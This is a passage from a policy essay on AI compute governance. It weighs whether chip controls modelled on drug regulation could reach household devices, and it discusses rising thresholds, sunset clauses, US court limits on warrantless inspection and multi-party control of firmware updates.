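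This answer is convincing for factories and data centres, because inspecting a few hundred large companies doesn't require watching anyone at home, and those companies already deal with regulators.

The comparison with drug regulation is weaker when the rules cover households, because drug regulators mostly register professionals. The US Drug Enforcement Administration has about two million registrants, mainly doctors, other health workers and pharmacies, in a country with more than 130 million households. The rules do affect patients directly through the sales database, which contains their names. A scheme that only recorded who bought each powerful gaming card would be fairly similar to that database, and many people might accept it.

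Usage licences and workload attestation would go much further than a pharmacy's record of a sale, because a controlled laptop would keep reporting for years. Nobody checks when a patient takes the pills. The closest medical equivalent is Abilify MyCite, an antipsychotic pill with a sensor that signals when it has been swallowed. US regulators approved it in 2017, and patients decide whether to use it and who sees the data.

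Drug laws also punish possession. Alexander acknowledges that enforcing bans can do harm, and gives the example of police raids on homes after cocaine was banned. If a law made owning an uncontrolled computer an offence, billions of people would be breaking it on the first day unless it exempted old devices. If it did exempt them, police would have to tell legal old computers from illegal new ones.

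Plan A avoids most of this by regulating the production of consumer chips instead of their use. Critics can still argue that a later government might use the same institutions to go further. Alexander concedes a similar risk with the plan's rules for AI models, since a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

### Thresholds and expiry dates

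A fixed threshold keeps officials from lowering it to cover more devices, but ordinary devices can still cross it as chips improve. A law could instead raise the threshold automatically. If it rose 35% a year, a threshold of 4,800 would reach about 97,000 after ten years, and ordinary laptops would stay well below it. However, the rule would also stop covering chips that were dangerous enough to regulate at the start. Defining covered chips by purpose, as Huizenga's text does, avoids this problem but makes evasion easier, because a manufacturer can market a powerful chip for another purpose.

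Expiry dates force legislators to vote again, though they often just renew the law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it and it lapsed only in March 2020. The mood in Congress doesn't favour expiry dates for chip rules. At the December 2026 hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

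Expiry is also harder to arrange for hardware than for a legal power. When a law lapses, the circuits it required are still in people's devices. If those devices need usage licences, legislators would have to specify in advance who unlocks them and how.

### What courts could stop

American courts would probably obstruct household controls much more than export rules. Huizenga's text applies a section of export law that exempts most decisions from the usual rule-making procedures and court review, so a company that disliked the Commerce Department's choice of mechanism would have few ways to challenge it. Export law gives the government little power over a computer that never leaves the country. Household controls would therefore need a new law, which people could challenge under the Constitution.

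The Supreme Court ruled in 1967 that housing inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a home without consent. It has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, and Congress might be able to add data centres to that list. In 2018 the court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a mobile operator. Random inspections of home computers, or a government record of every phone's position, would conflict with these decisions.

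But courts are slow, and they can't stop a programme that nobody knows about. The bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 began in 2006. The public learned of it from a leak in 2013, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised it. In countries without independent courts, the main check would be the kind of public and commercial resistance that defeated Green Dam.

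### Open designs and joint control

Publishing a chip's design lets outside engineers look for hidden functions, but they would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the design. Even a completely open chip can obey a signed order to enforce a new rule. Requiring the owner's approval for firmware updates would help more, because without it a manufacturer could add an off switch years after selling the device. However, owners could then also refuse updates that the regulator needed.

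Control could also be split so that extending the rules required more signatures than relaxing them. Suppose five independent bodies, such as a legislature, a court and three foreign governments, all had to approve any extension. If each had a 50% chance of approving a bad one, the chance that all five would approve it would be about 3%. That figure depends on the bodies deciding independently, which is least likely just after a disaster has frightened them all. A waiting period of several months would give them time to calm down, but it would delay an extension that really was urgent.
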